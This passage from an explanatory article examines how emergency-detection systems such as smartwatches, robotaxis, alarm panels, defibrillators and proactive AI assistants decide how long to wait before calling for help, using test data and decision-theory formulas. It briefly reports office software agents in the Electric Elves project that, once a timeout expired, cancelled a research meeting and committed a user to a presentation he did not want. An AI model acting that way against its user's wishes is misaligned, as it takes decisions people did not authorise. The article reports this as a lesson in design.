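But the chatbot only offers the connection, so a user who ignores the offer never reaches the counsellor. Asking the user for consent has the same gap. Closing it would mean alerting the counsellor without the user's agreement at that moment, as OpenAI does with its reviewers. The counsellor would then need a way to contact a user who had stopped typing. The article describes a possible arrangement and gives no trial results.

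### Passengers who fall asleep in robotaxis

Human review is difficult in robotaxis because the person checking the alarm isn't in the car. A taxi driver can shake a sleeping passenger awake, but Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has to rely on remote staff who look through the car's cameras and talk through its speakers.

TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* describes how Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute ride home in Los Angeles. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him and eventually called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip ended, and he was fine.

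Emergency crews in Austin call these incidents "sleepers", and the city recorded 99 of them in Waymo's first nine months there. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, said only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. If the remote assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Patterson told the city council that the calls use a lot of resources.

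The Austin figure is far lower than Finland's, where 98% of the calls from private centres were valid, but the two measure different things. A crash in which nobody was hurt could count as valid in Finland, while Patterson counted only people who went to hospital. The Austin figure also leaves out every passenger whom staff managed to wake. Robotaxi companies don't publish how many passengers their staff wake, so outsiders can't tell how many calls the staff prevent.

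Even so, remote staff may do worse with sleepers. After a crash or an accidental button press, most people are awake and can quickly say whether they need help. If a sleeper doesn't wake, staff have to judge from a camera view of a motionless person, and someone who is drunk and asleep can look much like someone who is dangerously ill. Human review adds little unless the reviewer can get information that the machine lacks.

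If the cameras or another sensor could reliably show breathing, dispatchers would have less reason to treat every silent passenger as a possible heart attack. But a passenger who is breathing may still need emergency help after an overdose or a stroke.

Waymo replies that its cars can be safer in an emergency than an ordinary taxi. David Margines, its director of product management, said that a taxi driver may not know how to respond, while Waymo has a specialised team that works with emergency crews. In December, a passenger on her way to hospital in San Francisco gave birth in the back seat. The car detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant called to check on her and contacted 911. Kasendar said his own experience made him more likely to use Waymo. These are fair points about having trained staff available, but they don't address the cost to a city of sending crews to people who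 are asleep.

They also don't say how long staff should try to wake someone before calling. Waymo's passenger safety plan of January 2026, reproduced in the trade union SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), says that staff typically answer riders' calls and chats within 60 seconds, but that figure covers people who ask for help. For medical events, the plan says that staff are trained to assist quickly and will contact 911 if a rider needs emergency services. It sets no deadline for contacting 911 when a rider doesn't respond. A short limit would send more crews to sleeping passengers, but a long one could delay help for someone in cardiac arrest until it was too late.

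## The case for a short countdown and then a call

A fixed countdown sets the deadline that Waymo's safety plan leaves out. The device warns the user loudly, waits a set number of seconds and then calls for help, so nobody has to judge in the moment how long to keep trying. Most consumer devices that can automatically call the emergency services work this way.

A short countdown gives someone who has tripped and got up again the few seconds they need to cancel the call, which someone who is unconscious can't do. Real emergencies should therefore make up a much larger share of the alerts still unanswered at the end of the countdown than of all alerts. In the first section's invented example, where users cancel 95% of the false alarms, that share rises from under 1% to about 15% at most.

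Supporters accept that many of the calls that go through after a countdown will be unnecessary, and they prefer that to leaving an unconscious person on the floor. A countdown also needs no staff to review alarms, and it works for someone who can't confirm that they need help.

### The burglar alarm's 30 seconds

Burglar alarms used countdowns long before watches did. The relevant US standard for alarm control panels is ANSI/SIA CP-01. The Security Industry Association (SIA, 2019) describes the current edition as a set of recommended design features for reducing false alarms in homes and businesses.

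Under CP-01, after an alarm goes off, the panel waits through an "abort window" before signalling the monitoring centre, so that the user can cancel. The default was 30 seconds, and installers could set it from 15 to 45, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Standards Keep Your Alarm Panels Under Control*. Some dealers avoided the panels because the settings were too restrictive. A 2010 revision kept the default but let installers set the delay to zero, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Proposed CP-01 Panel Standard Changes Endorsed by SIAC*.

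The window suits burglar alarms because users cause many of the false ones. A homeowner who has just mistyped the code is still at the keypad and can correct the mistake. Napco, which makes alarm panels, says the time allowed for entering the code and the abort window together should not exceed one minute.

Fire alarms get no abort window. An extra 30 seconds makes little difference to most burglaries, but a fire can spread and trap people in that time. Burnt toast also sets off smoke alarms, often when the cook is nearby and able to cancel. The standard's exemption for fire trades more false alarms at the monitoring centre for a faster response to real fires.

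On one of its panels, Bosch also exempts the panic button and the duress code, a passcode that users enter when an intruder forces them to switch off the alarm. The reason is probably different here, since a cancellation may come from an intruder standing next to the user. The previous section raised a similar doubt about cancellations by suicidal ChatGPT users.

By this logic, a stopped heart is more like a fire than a burglary, and it should get a shorter wait than a fall. But the comparison doesn't justify removing the watch's countdown. A fire panel that signals at once still alerts a monitoring centre, where someone may be able to check before sending a fire engine. A watch calls the emergency services directly, so the countdown is the last chance to stop a false call.

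### Watches and phones, second by second

Watch and phone makers also vary the wait by type of emergency. The timings below come from the current instructions of Apple, Google and Samsung.

| Device and emergency | Before the final countdown | Final countdown | Detection to call | What stops the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch, hard fall | Immediate alert, then about 60 s without movement | 30 s | About 90 s | Tapping Cancel. The watch makes no automatic call if the wearer is moving. |
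| Apple iPhone or Watch, car crash | 10 s alert | 30 s | 40 s | Cancelling on the screen |
| Google Pixel Watch, hard fall | About 30 s of silent waiting | 60 s | About 90 s | Tapping "I'm OK" |
| Google Pixel Watch, car crash | None | 60 s | 60 s | Tapping "I'm OK" |
| Google Pixel Watch, loss of pulse | 15 s check-in | 20 s | 35 s | Moving or tapping during the check-in, but only tapping during the countdown |
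| Samsung Galaxy Watch, hard fall | None | 60 s | 60 s, then a message to the wearer's contacts | Cancelling on the screen |

Google's shortest wait is for a stopped pulse and its longest is for a fall, which fits the reasoning behind the fire exemption. But after a car crash, Apple waits 40 seconds and Google waits 60, although the danger is the same. Neither company explains in its instructions why it chose that wait.

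Apple has also doubled the time users have to cancel a crash call. According to Apple's guide to watchOS 9, the version current when crash detection launched, users had 20 seconds. By watchOS 11, Apple had extended the final countdown from 10 seconds to 30, for a total of 40. Apple gives no reason for the change, though the original version had led to many false calls from ski slopes, and MacRumors reported that some skiers in thick clothing didn't notice the alert. The change also delays the call by 20 seconds for every driver who is unconscious after a real crash.

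The Apple and Google fall detectors both call for help after about 90 seconds. The Apple Watch alerts the wearer immediately, so she has all of that time to respond. According to Google, the Pixel Watch first waits about 30 seconds to see whether she moves. Someone who gets straight up may therefore never see an alert, but someone lying still has only about 60 seconds to respond.

People who can respond don't have to wait for the countdown to end. Google's fall alert has an "I fell & need help" button next to "I'm OK", and Apple's alerts have a slider that starts the call. Only people who can't respond, or don't notice the alert, wait the full time. This limits the total delay, but most of it affects unconscious people, who may need help most urgently.

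On Samsung's Galaxy Watch7 and Watch Ultra, the wearer can switch between the different approaches with one setting, which requires a swipe before the watch calls an emergency number after a fall. With that setting on, the watch no longer calls if the wearer doesn't respond.

Makers also differ on whether the user has to opt in to automatic calling. Apple turns on crash detection by default and fall detection for anyone who gives an age of 55 or over during set-up. Many of these users will never have deliberately chosen automatic calling. Google's pulse detector stays off until the wearer turns it on, so its users have at least agreed in advance to an automatic call.

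### Testing a pulse detector without waiting for hearts to stop

Google's pulse detector has some of the most detailed public evidence for this approach. Cardiac arrests are too rare for its developers to have tested it by giving people watches and waiting. At 50 to 100 arrests a year per 100,000 people, recording 100 would require at least 100,000 people to wear the watch for a year. Shah and Sunshine estimate that capturing hundreds would take millions of person-years.

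Doctors sometimes test an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart back into a normal rhythm, by temporarily causing ventricular fibrillation. This is a common cause of cardiac arrest in which the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood. The developers began with patients who were already due to have this test. The patients wore a watch during it, which gave the developers recordings from the wrist during fibrillation.

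Defibrillator tests could not supply enough data to build a detector, so the developers used a safer substitute, an inflatable cuff (a pneumatic tourniquet) that cuts off the blood supply to the wrist. The strength of the pulse signal did not differ significantly between the tourniquet and the defibrillator tests. The watch's optical sensor measures blood flow only at the wrist, so when that flow stops, the signal can be much the same whether or not the heart is beating.

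A tourniquet is an imperfect substitute for cardiac arrest. Finding no significant difference between the two signals doesn't prove that they are identical. The tourniquet also leaves the rest of the body working normally, whereas a person in cardiac arrest may gasp or jerk. These movements could matter because the detector looks for pulse loss only when the arm is still.

The FDA (2025), the US regulator that cleared the feature for sale, published a summary of the tests by Google's subsidiary Fitbit. The developers used more than 100,000 hours of everyday data from hundreds of people, plus simulated pulse losses from 99 people. They split the data by person to keep anyone's recordings from appearing in both the training set and the final test set. They also locked the algorithm before the final test so they could not adjust it to fit the results.

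The algorithm runs the three checks described in the first section. Their order saves battery power because the first check uses sensors that are usually already running. Google designed the whole detection stage to take less than a minute. The background checks can take up to 20 seconds of that, according to Google's user instructions, *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025).

The notice window opens only after all three checks. For the first 15 seconds, the watch vibrates and shows an "I'm OK" button. A tap, a movement or a returning pulse clears the alert. If none of these happens, the watch adds a loud sound and starts a 20-second countdown, which the wearer can stop only by tapping an X.

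Google doesn't explain why movement stops counting after the first 15 seconds. One advantage is that a bystander who rolls the wearer over or starts chest compressions can't cancel the call by moving the wearer's arm. If nobody taps the X, the watch calls the emergency number, reports a loss of pulse and an unresponsive wearer, and gives the location. Including detection and notice, the call should start within about 95 seconds of the pulse stopping.

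### What the tests found

In *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch*, the detector caught 67.23% of the pulse losses that researchers simulated with a tourniquet (margin of error 64.32% to 70.05%). The FDA summary reports a similar 69.3% across 135 people, which falls to 64.5% after adjustment for the detector's performance when people simulated a collapse.

About a third of pulse losses would never lead to a call, however short the notice window. This is partly because the three checks used to avoid false alarms are strict.

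The watch made one unintended emergency call in 21.67 user-years across two studies. One call is too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the true rate were one false call every ten user-years, a result this good would not be very surprising. Google's instructions report one false call in 7.75 user-years from a single study, which looks almost three times worse but is also based on one call.

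In one validation study, the check-ins appeared 16 times, and users cleared 15 of them. Without a notice window, all 16 would have led to calls.

The FDA summary also includes data from everyday use, where users cleared more than 98% of notices. The watch placed one call, needed or not, per 75 person-years. If both figures describe the same group of users, the average wearer received at least one notice every 18 months, and the window stopped at least 49 of every 50 potential calls.

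This is strong evidence that a short window can prevent most false calls, at least when the detector is already strict. It is weaker evidence of how often people deliberately veto a call. The watch clears the first check-in by itself if it detects movement or a pulse, so the 98% may include people who never noticed the alert.

The FDA's clearance also doesn't establish that 35 seconds is the best length. The agency compared the feature with an older Fitbit feature that warns users about irregular heart rhythms but calls nobody. Fitbit also had 19 people respond to check-ins in simulated situations and concluded that the feature was safe and effective. The clearance summary includes no comparison of shorter and longer windows, such as the 10 and 20 seconds that Hup and colleagues studied in 2026.

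### How much good the call could do

Shah and Sunshine argue for an automatic call because they estimate that half to three-quarters of cardiac arrests outside hospital are unwitnessed. In Seattle and the surrounding county, 20% of people survive a witnessed cardiac arrest, compared with 4% for an unwitnessed one. If a watch could raise the survival rate for unwitnessed arrests to that for witnessed ones, it would save one life for about every six unwitnessed arrests.

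That estimate is optimistic because a bystander can start chest compressions as well as call for help, while a watch can only call. Adjusting only for the pulse losses that the detector misses raises the figure from six arrests per life saved to about nine. The 35-second window also reduces the chance of survival, which Shah and Sunshine estimate falls by 7–10% for every minute without resuscitation.

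Researchers have since tested other wrist detectors on real cardiac arrests. For the person who fell 8 to 10 seconds after losing a pulse, they ran the detector on the recorded data afterwards. The alert in *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable* lasted 40 seconds and ended once the wearer's implanted defibrillator restored a normal pulse. A 35-second window starting with the alert would have led to a call about five seconds before the alert ended. The call would hardly have been a mistake, because the wearer would still have had good reason to see a doctor.

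False alerts can last longer than a short countdown. *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* reports three, which lasted 57, 120 and 139 seconds. A watch that waited 35 seconds for the pulse signal to recover would have made a false call each time. Since the sensors can't be relied on to correct themselves within a short window, somebody has to respond to stop a false call. The patients in this study were sedated and couldn't have responded.

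### The same wait for a sleeper and a walker

A fixed window gives everyone the same time, although some people need much less than others. An alert person out for a walk will probably notice a vibrating watch within seconds. If she hasn't responded after 15 seconds, something may well be wrong, and waiting another 20 only delays help. But a healthy person in a deep sleep could miss the vibration for the full 35 seconds.

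Sleepers are a particular problem for the pulse detector. Google warns that someone who falls asleep on an arm can compress it and set off a false alert. The watch then detects no motion and no pulse at the wrist, so the sensor data can look very much like cardiac arrest. The person may also sleep through the vibration, and the loud sound doesn't start until the last 20 seconds.

A false alert can also start if the wearer takes the watch off but the sensors still register it as on the wrist. The wearer may be in the shower while the watch counts down on a bedside table.

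Google has not tested the feature on people diagnosed with cognitive impairment, who may need longer to understand the alert, so the 98% clearance rate may not apply to them. Google also says the feature isn't intended for people with coronary artery disease or another known high risk of sudden cardiac death, which excludes many of the people most likely to need an automatic call.

Google could help a sleeper without lengthening the wait by starting the loud sound at the beginning of the window. The sleeper would get 35 seconds of noise instead of 20, and the sound might bring someone from the next room. But most alerts are false, and sounding an alarm every time would disturb meetings and sleeping partners. Some wearers would probably turn the feature off.

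### Why supporters still prefer a fixed time

Supporters of a fixed countdown reply that a simple rule is easier to learn, test and predict than one that changes with each alarm.

The most convincing argument for a fixed countdown is that it is easier to test. Everyone with Google's pulse detector gets the same 15-second check-in and 20-second countdown, so every notice adds evidence about the same rule. If the watch chose from many waits, its makers would have fewer results for each one, and they would also have to check that it chose sensibly in situations they had not tested. The detector's neural network only helps decide whether to start the check-in, so it can miss an emergency or raise a false alarm, but it can't extend the countdown.

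A predictable wait also helps the person who answers the call. A dispatcher who knows Google's system can tell that the wearer has missed two alerts over 35 seconds. If the wait varied, the recorded message would need to include its length so the dispatcher could judge how strongly the lack of response suggested an emergency.

Whether users learn the rule is less clear. A Pixel Watch has different sequences for falls, crashes and loss of pulse, and moving the wrist clears only the first part of one of them. Someone who gets a notice every year or so has little chance to practise. But according to the FDA summary, people in everyday use could respond correctly after only reading the product's instructions. A clear alert with an obvious button may work even if the wearer has forgotten how long the countdown lasts.

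A fixed time also doesn't have to be the same for everyone. Wearers of Samsung's Galaxy Watch8 can choose the length of the countdown after a fall and whether the watch calls automatically, according to O2's *How to turn fall detection on your Samsung Galaxy Watch8*. A heavy sleeper could choose a longer countdown and still know exactly when the watch would call. But the longer wait would also apply during the day, even if a fall in the street knocked her unconscious.

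## The case for working out the wait for each alarm

Supporters of the fourth view want the agent to choose the wait when the alarm goes off, so that a heavy sleeper could have a long countdown in bed and a short one in the street.

The usual way to make such a choice is to multiply the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities, add the results, and pick the option with the highest total, called its expected utility. Researchers worked out much of this theory for office software, long before watches could call an ambulance.

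### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that looked for meetings in a user's email and helped put them in the calendar. For each message the user opened, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. Based on that estimate, it opened the calendar, asked the user first, or did nothing.

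A program choosing between acting and doing nothing faces four possible outcomes, because the user may or may not want the help. Horvitz gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. Acting and doing nothing are equally good at some probability that the user wants help, called the threshold, and acting is better above it. For an emergency call, the same algebra gives a threshold of C / (C + B), where C is the harm done by a false call and B is the benefit of calling in a real emergency. If a needed call does 99 times as much good as a false call does harm, the agent should call whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1%.

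An agent that can ask before acting needs two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting. A needless question usually bothers people less than a needless action, but asking is slower than acting when the user does want help. LookOut therefore did nothing when the probability that the user wanted help was low, asked when it was moderate, and acted when it was high.

LookOut also varied how long it waited for an answer, based on the probability that the user wanted help, and it waited longer if it heard "hmm" or "uh". If no answer came, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That default suits a calendar, where a user who ignores the offer is probably busy, but a person who doesn't respond after a hard fall may be unconscious.

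### Ask, wait five minutes, then act

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied agents that hand a decision to a human but wait only a limited time for an answer. They write H(5)A for a plan in which the agent waits up to five minutes and then decides for itself. In this notation, a 30-second countdown followed by a call is H(0.5)A.

The expected utility of such a plan, with a time limit T, is

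EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)·[Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [Q_A(T) − W(T)]·∫_T^∞ P(t) dt

Here P(t) describes how likely the human is to answer at time t. Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's decision and the agent's, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until t. The first part of the equation covers cases where the human answers within the limit. The second covers cases where the human would have answered later or not at all, so the agent decides. Scerri and colleagues find the best limit by differentiating the equation and setting the result to zero.

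In the same analysis, the agent should have a time limit and take the decision back only if the expected harm from waiting longer eventually outweighs the advantage of the human's judgment over its own. If harm builds up at a steady rate and the human stays equally likely to answer in every minute, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting indefinitely. Emergency alerts don't fit those conditions. People who can cancel an alert on their wrist mostly do so within seconds, so an answer becomes less likely the longer the silence lasts.

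The theory came out of a trial that ran into trouble. *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective on the project, describes almost a dozen software assistants that ran in an office at the University of Southern California from June to December 2000. Each assistant, called Friday, worked for one person and did jobs such as rescheduling meetings and ordering lunch.

Friday originally learned from its user's past choices when to act and when to ask. Once it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat waiting in meeting rooms. The researchers added a five-minute limit. On one occasion when the limit ran out, a Friday agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and on another, a Friday agent volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give.

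Some failures were unrelated to the limit. One Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it did not account for the burden of repeated small delays on the other people.

Five minutes was a poor limit because users' response times varied so much. On average, they took five minutes to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld computer and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. If, as Scerri and colleagues assume, a user is equally likely to answer in any minute, a five-minute limit would get an answer from 63% of users at their desks and 8% of those on handhelds. The researchers calculate that the limit works well when the agent's decisions are about as good as the user's, but very badly when the user's are ten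 times better.

They replaced the rule with a planner that changed its strategy as the user moved around and the meeting approached. Over several months it made many thousands of decisions, which they judged consistently sensible. Part of its success came from Friday's ability to postpone a meeting to give its user more time. Agents responding to emergencies such as cardiac arrest don't have that option.

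### Finding the best wait

The emergency version of the problem is simpler in another way, because the agent does only one thing when time runs out. Let p be the base rate, the share of alarms that are real. The delay cost, L(T), is the expected harm of calling T seconds later in a real emergency. The response curve, F(T), is the share of false alarms that users have cancelled by then. The expected cost of a wait of T seconds is

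p·L(T) + (1 − p)·C·(1 − F(T))

The first term is the harm to people in real emergencies, and the second is the cost of false alarms that nobody cancels. This version assumes that people in real emergencies never cancel, and it leaves out the annoyance of the alert.

One more second of waiting harms people with real emergencies but lets a few more users cancel false alarms. At the best wait, if it is longer than zero, the two effects balance:

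p·L′(T) = (1 − p)·C·f(T)

L′(T) is the extra harm per second of delay, and f(T), the slope of F, is the share of false alarms that users are cancelling per second at time T. The agent should keep waiting while the left side is smaller than the right, and should already have called if it is larger.

The equation can have two solutions. Nobody can cancel in the first fraction of a second, because people have to notice the alert and reach the button. Cancellations then come quickly for a few seconds and tail off, so the two sides may be equal once as the cancellation rate rises and again as it falls. The earlier solution is a bad time to call, because many users would have cancelled just afterwards. The later one is the candidate for the best wait, but a designer still has to compare it with calling at once.

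The best wait is zero when p·L(T) is greater than (1 − p)·C·F(T) for every possible wait, because any delay then does more harm than the false calls it prevents would. This can happen when the emergency is almost certainly real, when false calls do little harm, or when delay is very dangerous. It also happens when the user can't respond. For the sedated hospital patients in the wrist-detector study described earlier, F would stay at zero, and a notice window would only delay the call.

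The best wait is also shorter when some users never answer. Suppose half of all false alarms come from watches left on bedside tables. No window can prevent those false calls, so each extra second prevents only half as many as it would if everyone wore their watch. Each second still does the same harm to people in real emergencies, so the harm of waiting outweighs the benefit sooner. When many false alarms go unanswered, a longer countdown helps only if those users would eventually respond.

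### How silence changes the odds

The response curve also shows how much more likely an alarm is to be real once it has gone unanswered. If people in real emergencies never cancel, the chance after t seconds of silence is

p / (p + (1 − p)·(1 − F(t)))

Hup and colleagues provide figures for F from an experiment in which people wore a watch for a day and cancelled its alerts as quickly as they could. They estimate that users cancelled 98.3% of vibrating alerts within 10 seconds and 99.6% within 20.

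If 1% of 10,000 alarms are real, 100 are real and 9,900 are false. After 10 seconds, the 100 real alarms and about 168 false ones remain uncancelled, so an uncancelled alarm has a 37% chance of being real. After 20 seconds, only about 40 false alarms remain, and the chance is 72%. Small errors in F can change these chances considerably. Across the experiment's margins of error, the chance ranges from 26% to 50% at 10 seconds and from 56% to 91% at 20 seconds.

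At 37%, calling is much better than never calling if a needed call does far more good than a false one does harm. But waiting longer than 10 seconds may be better still, because some users would cancel in the next few seconds. The agent can use Horvitz's threshold to decide whether to call and the balance equation to decide when.

An agent can apply that second rule at every moment. It updates its estimate of the chance of an emergency, then compares the harm of waiting one more second with the chance that the user is about to cancel. If nothing new happens, it calls at the time the equation first gave. If the user moves or the pulse signal returns, the agent can wait longer than it first planned.

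The response curve has to match the alarm, though. If only half of the wearers who had fallen asleep on an arm cancelled within 20 seconds, silence would raise the chance of an emergency from 1% to 2%. An agent that used the curve for people who are awake would put that chance at 72% and call for help with far too much confidence.

Users who never answer also limit how strong the evidence from silence can get. If 1% of alarms are real and 5% of false alarms are never answered, the probability of a real emergency can't rise above 17%, however long the agent waits. In Hup and colleagues' experiment, 6 of the 416 alerts went uncancelled for a full minute. If the same share of false alarms in general were never answered, the limit would be 41%. The six may include alerts that only beeped, which people were slower to cancel, so the limit for vibrating alerts could be higher.

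### Ten seconds or twenty?

Once someone decides how many false calls are as bad as one death, they can use the same numbers to work out how long to wait. Hup and colleagues use two figures from earlier research on cardiac arrest outside hospital. About 7.5% of patients survive when someone attempts resuscitation, and each minute of delay cuts the chance of survival by a relative 6%, so it falls from 7.5% to about 7.05% after one minute.

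Waiting 20 seconds instead of 10 delays the call by a sixth of a minute, which multiplies the chance of survival by 0.94 to the power of 1/6, or about 0.99. Survival drops from 7.5% to 7.42%, which is one extra death in about 1,300 cardiac arrests. If 1% of alarms are real, those 1,300 arrests come with 128,700 false alarms. The longer wait lets users cancel another 1.3% of the false alarms, which prevents about 1,700 false calls.

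So the 20-second wait is better unless losing one life is worse than about 1,700 false calls. If a designer valued a life at $10 million, each false call would have to do about $6,000 of harm to justify the longer wait.

Repeating the calculation for other waits shows how quickly the benefit shrinks. The last row uses Hup and colleagues' estimate that users would cancel 99.9% of alerts within 35 seconds, the length of Google's window for a stopped pulse.

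| Change in the wait | False calls prevented per 10,000 alarms | Extra deaths per 10,000 alarms | False calls prevented per extra death |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 10 s | 9,732 | 0.08 | About 126,000 |
| From 10 to 20 s | 129 | 0.08 | About 1,700 |
| From 20 to 35 s | 30 | 0.12 | About 260 |

Nearly all the benefit of waiting comes in the first 10 seconds. Someone who thinks a life outweighs 10,000 false calls should choose 10 seconds from this list, and someone who puts the figure at 1,000 should choose 20. Hup and colleagues recommend a window of 10 to 20 seconds and argue that Google should shorten its own window significantly.

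If one life counts the same as exactly 1,700 false calls, waits of 10 and 20 seconds are equally good, but a wait between them is better. If the share of false alarms left uncancelled falls at a constant rate of about 13% a second between those two measured points, the best wait from the balance equation is about 14 seconds. Doubling either the odds that the alarm is real or the harm per second would shorten that wait by about five seconds.

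The figure of 1,700 depends on inputs that could easily be wrong. The next table changes them one at a time.

| Input changed | False calls prevented per extra death, going from 10 to 20 s |
|---|---|
| None | 1,700 |
| Base rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | 17,000 |
| Base rate of 10% | 150 |
| Survival of 4%, as for unwitnessed arrests in the Seattle area | 3,100 |
| Survival of 20%, as for witnessed ones | 630 |
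| Survival falls by 10% of itself per minute | 990 |
| Both response figures at the low end of their margins | 2,700 |
| Both response figures at the high end | 1,200 |
| The alert only beeps | 7,800 |

The last row comes from the same experiment, in which users cancelled 89.4% of beeping alerts within 10 seconds and 95.5% within 20. A worse alert justifies a longer wait, but making the watch vibrate would be better, since it prevents false calls without delaying ambulances.

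What matters most is the base rate, the share of alarms that are real emergencies. An estimate of 1% is high. If there are 100 cardiac arrests a year per 100,000 people, a detector that caught every one could reach 1% only if it gave each wearer no more than one false alarm every ten years. Google's pulse detector gives the average wearer a notice at least once every 18 months, which suggests a base rate of 0.1% at most. At 0.1%, 20 seconds of silence would raise the chance of an emergency to 20%, compared with 72% at a base rate of 1%.

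Less selective detectors do far worse. Hup and colleagues calculate that one produces 511 false alarms per user-year. In an ordinary population, no more than about one in 2,000 of the alarms still unanswered after 20 seconds would be real. Even with that window, the detector would make two false calls per user-year, which they suspect is too many for practical use. No choice of wait can make such a detector practical without a better algorithm or wearers at much higher risk.

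### A defibrillator that allows for sleep and falls

The balance equation gives a different wait for each kind of alarm, and one existing design tries to vary its wait accordingly. *Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator Having Adjustable Alarm Time* (Foshee, Finch and colleagues, 2021), a US patent, describes a defibrillator that people at risk of cardiac arrest wear as a vest or harness. When it detects a dangerous heart rhythm, it sounds an alarm and then gives a shock unless the wearer responds, for instance by pressing a cancel switch.

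The device first waits for a confirmation time, checking that the rhythm has continued before it alerts anyone. It then sounds the alarm and waits for a response time, during which the wearer can stop the shock. Conventional devices already vary the confirmation time by rhythm. Foshee and colleagues give 45 seconds as an example for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that may stop by itself and may leave the patient conscious. For ventricular fibrillation, which rarely stops by itself, they give 5 seconds in one passage and 15 in another.

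They add a motion sensor. If the wearer goes from upright to sitting or lying within about five seconds, or hits the ground hard, the device counts this as a fall and shortens the confirmation time, whichever rhythm it has detected. It can also shorten the response time if the wearer then lies still, or wait longer if the wearer keeps moving.

This fits the balance equation well. A sudden fall during a dangerous rhythm makes a real emergency more likely and suggests that the heart is no longer pumping enough blood, so delay does more harm. A person who is still is less likely to respond. Continuous movement can disturb the electrodes and make the heart rate look higher than it is, which makes a false alarm more likely.

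Sleep lengthens the response time because someone who has just woken may be disoriented. The device can infer sleep when the wearer has been lying down for 30 minutes with little movement, and a slower heart rate can confirm it. A bathroom trip of less than three minutes doesn't reset the setting.

The case for waiting longer during sleep is weaker than the case for calling sooner after a fall. A longer window helps a sleeper who would wake after 30 seconds, but it delays help for one in cardiac arrest. Under the equation, a longer wait is better only if enough people wake and cancel during the extra seconds. Hup and colleagues suggest separate day and night settings for watches that can recognise sleep, but they ran no alerts at night. Foshee and colleagues do not report how quickly sleeping patients respond, and their times are examples from a patent application, not trial results.

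A device that can both give a shock and call for help could call sooner than it shocks, because a needless shock hurts the wearer while a needless call mostly burdens other people. Foshee and colleagues allow the defibrillator to contact an emergency service in addition to giving a shock or instead of it.

### An AI assistant with a moving threshold

A defibrillator uses a few well-understood signals from posture and heart rhythm, but an AI assistant has to judge from messier evidence, such as what the user is typing. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for deciding when such an assistant should offer unrequested help, for example to a programmer whose code keeps failing.

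PRISM estimates two probabilities, that the user needs help and that the user would accept an offer. It speaks only if the chance of acceptance is at least

C_FA / (C_FA + p_need·C_FN)

where C_FA is the cost of an unwanted offer, C_FN is the cost of failing to help and p_need is the chance that the user needs help. If failing to help is twice as bad as interrupting, a 90% chance of need puts the threshold at 36%, and a 10% chance puts it at 83%. When need is certain, the formula has the same shape as Horvitz's threshold.

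If the estimate is close to the threshold, PRISM runs a slower round of reasoning before deciding. In one test it did so for about 11% of cases, and response times for the slowest cases rose only from 176 to 196 milliseconds. The extra reasoning therefore need not use up much of a notice window.

Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on 233 recordings of people coding, writing and going about daily life. About 23% of its offers of help were unwanted, compared with 28% for DeepSeek-R1, the larger model that had trained it, and 50% for an earlier model specialised in the same task. PRISM still offered help in nearly 99% of the moments when it was welcome. A panel of three AI models judged which offers were welcome, and its verdicts matched those of a majority of human judges in 89% of a sample of 229 events.

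PRISM would need changes before it could handle emergencies. An unconscious person can't accept anything, so PRISM would have to estimate the chance that the person would want the call, instead of the chance that they would accept help. PRISM also decides whether to speak, not how long to wait for a reply. And it treats both costs as constant, although Fu and colleagues acknowledge that failing to help does more harm as a deadline approaches. In a cardiac arrest, that growing harm is the main reason to limit the wait.

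### When the inputs are wrong

Opponents of adaptive waits reply that nobody knows the inputs. The base rate of emergencies differs between wearers, how quickly a wearer responds depends on whether they are in a meeting or a deep sleep, and the harm of delay depends on an emergency the agent has only guessed at. With poor inputs, a precise formula may do worse than a simple countdown.

One of PRISM's own tests supports this objection. Before the special training, the underlying model's probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often events actually happened. With those probabilities, a fixed threshold of 50% beat the moving one. It caught 92% of the moments when help was welcome, compared with 72% for the moving threshold, and fewer of its offers were unwanted (28% compared with 32%). A third rule, which set the threshold from the two costs alone, caught only 39%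 of the moments when help was welcome.

Training and recalibration largely fixed this for PRISM, but its designers could check their probabilities against hundreds of labelled examples. The maker of a pulse detector has few real cardiac arrests to check against. Fu and colleagues also warn that their probabilities could become unreliable if conditions change after release.

Supporters can answer that a rough wait is usually good enough. In the worked example, which counts one life as equal to 1,700 false calls, the best wait was about 14 seconds. Choosing 10 or 20 seconds instead adds the equivalent of about 22 false calls per 10,000 alarms, while having no window adds the equivalent of more than 9,600.

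That answer also weakens the case for adjusting every alarm by a second or two. The benefit of adapting the wait comes mostly from large differences, such as those between a stopped heart and a fall, or between a sleeper and someone walking. A few settings could provide most of that benefit. Google's watch already has separate waits for falls, crashes and a lost pulse, and a night setting would be a small addition.

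### Waits that users can't predict

A wait that changes with each alarm is harder to learn than a fixed one. A wearer who had 40 seconds to cancel last time may assume she has 40 again and finish her sentence first, but this time the watch calls after 15. A visible countdown helps if she looks at it, but a vibration alone doesn't show how much time is left.

If she sets off many false alarms, perhaps because she plays tennis, an agent that learns from them will rate the next alarm as less likely to be real and wait longer. This will usually be right, but it will delay her ambulance if she collapses on the court.

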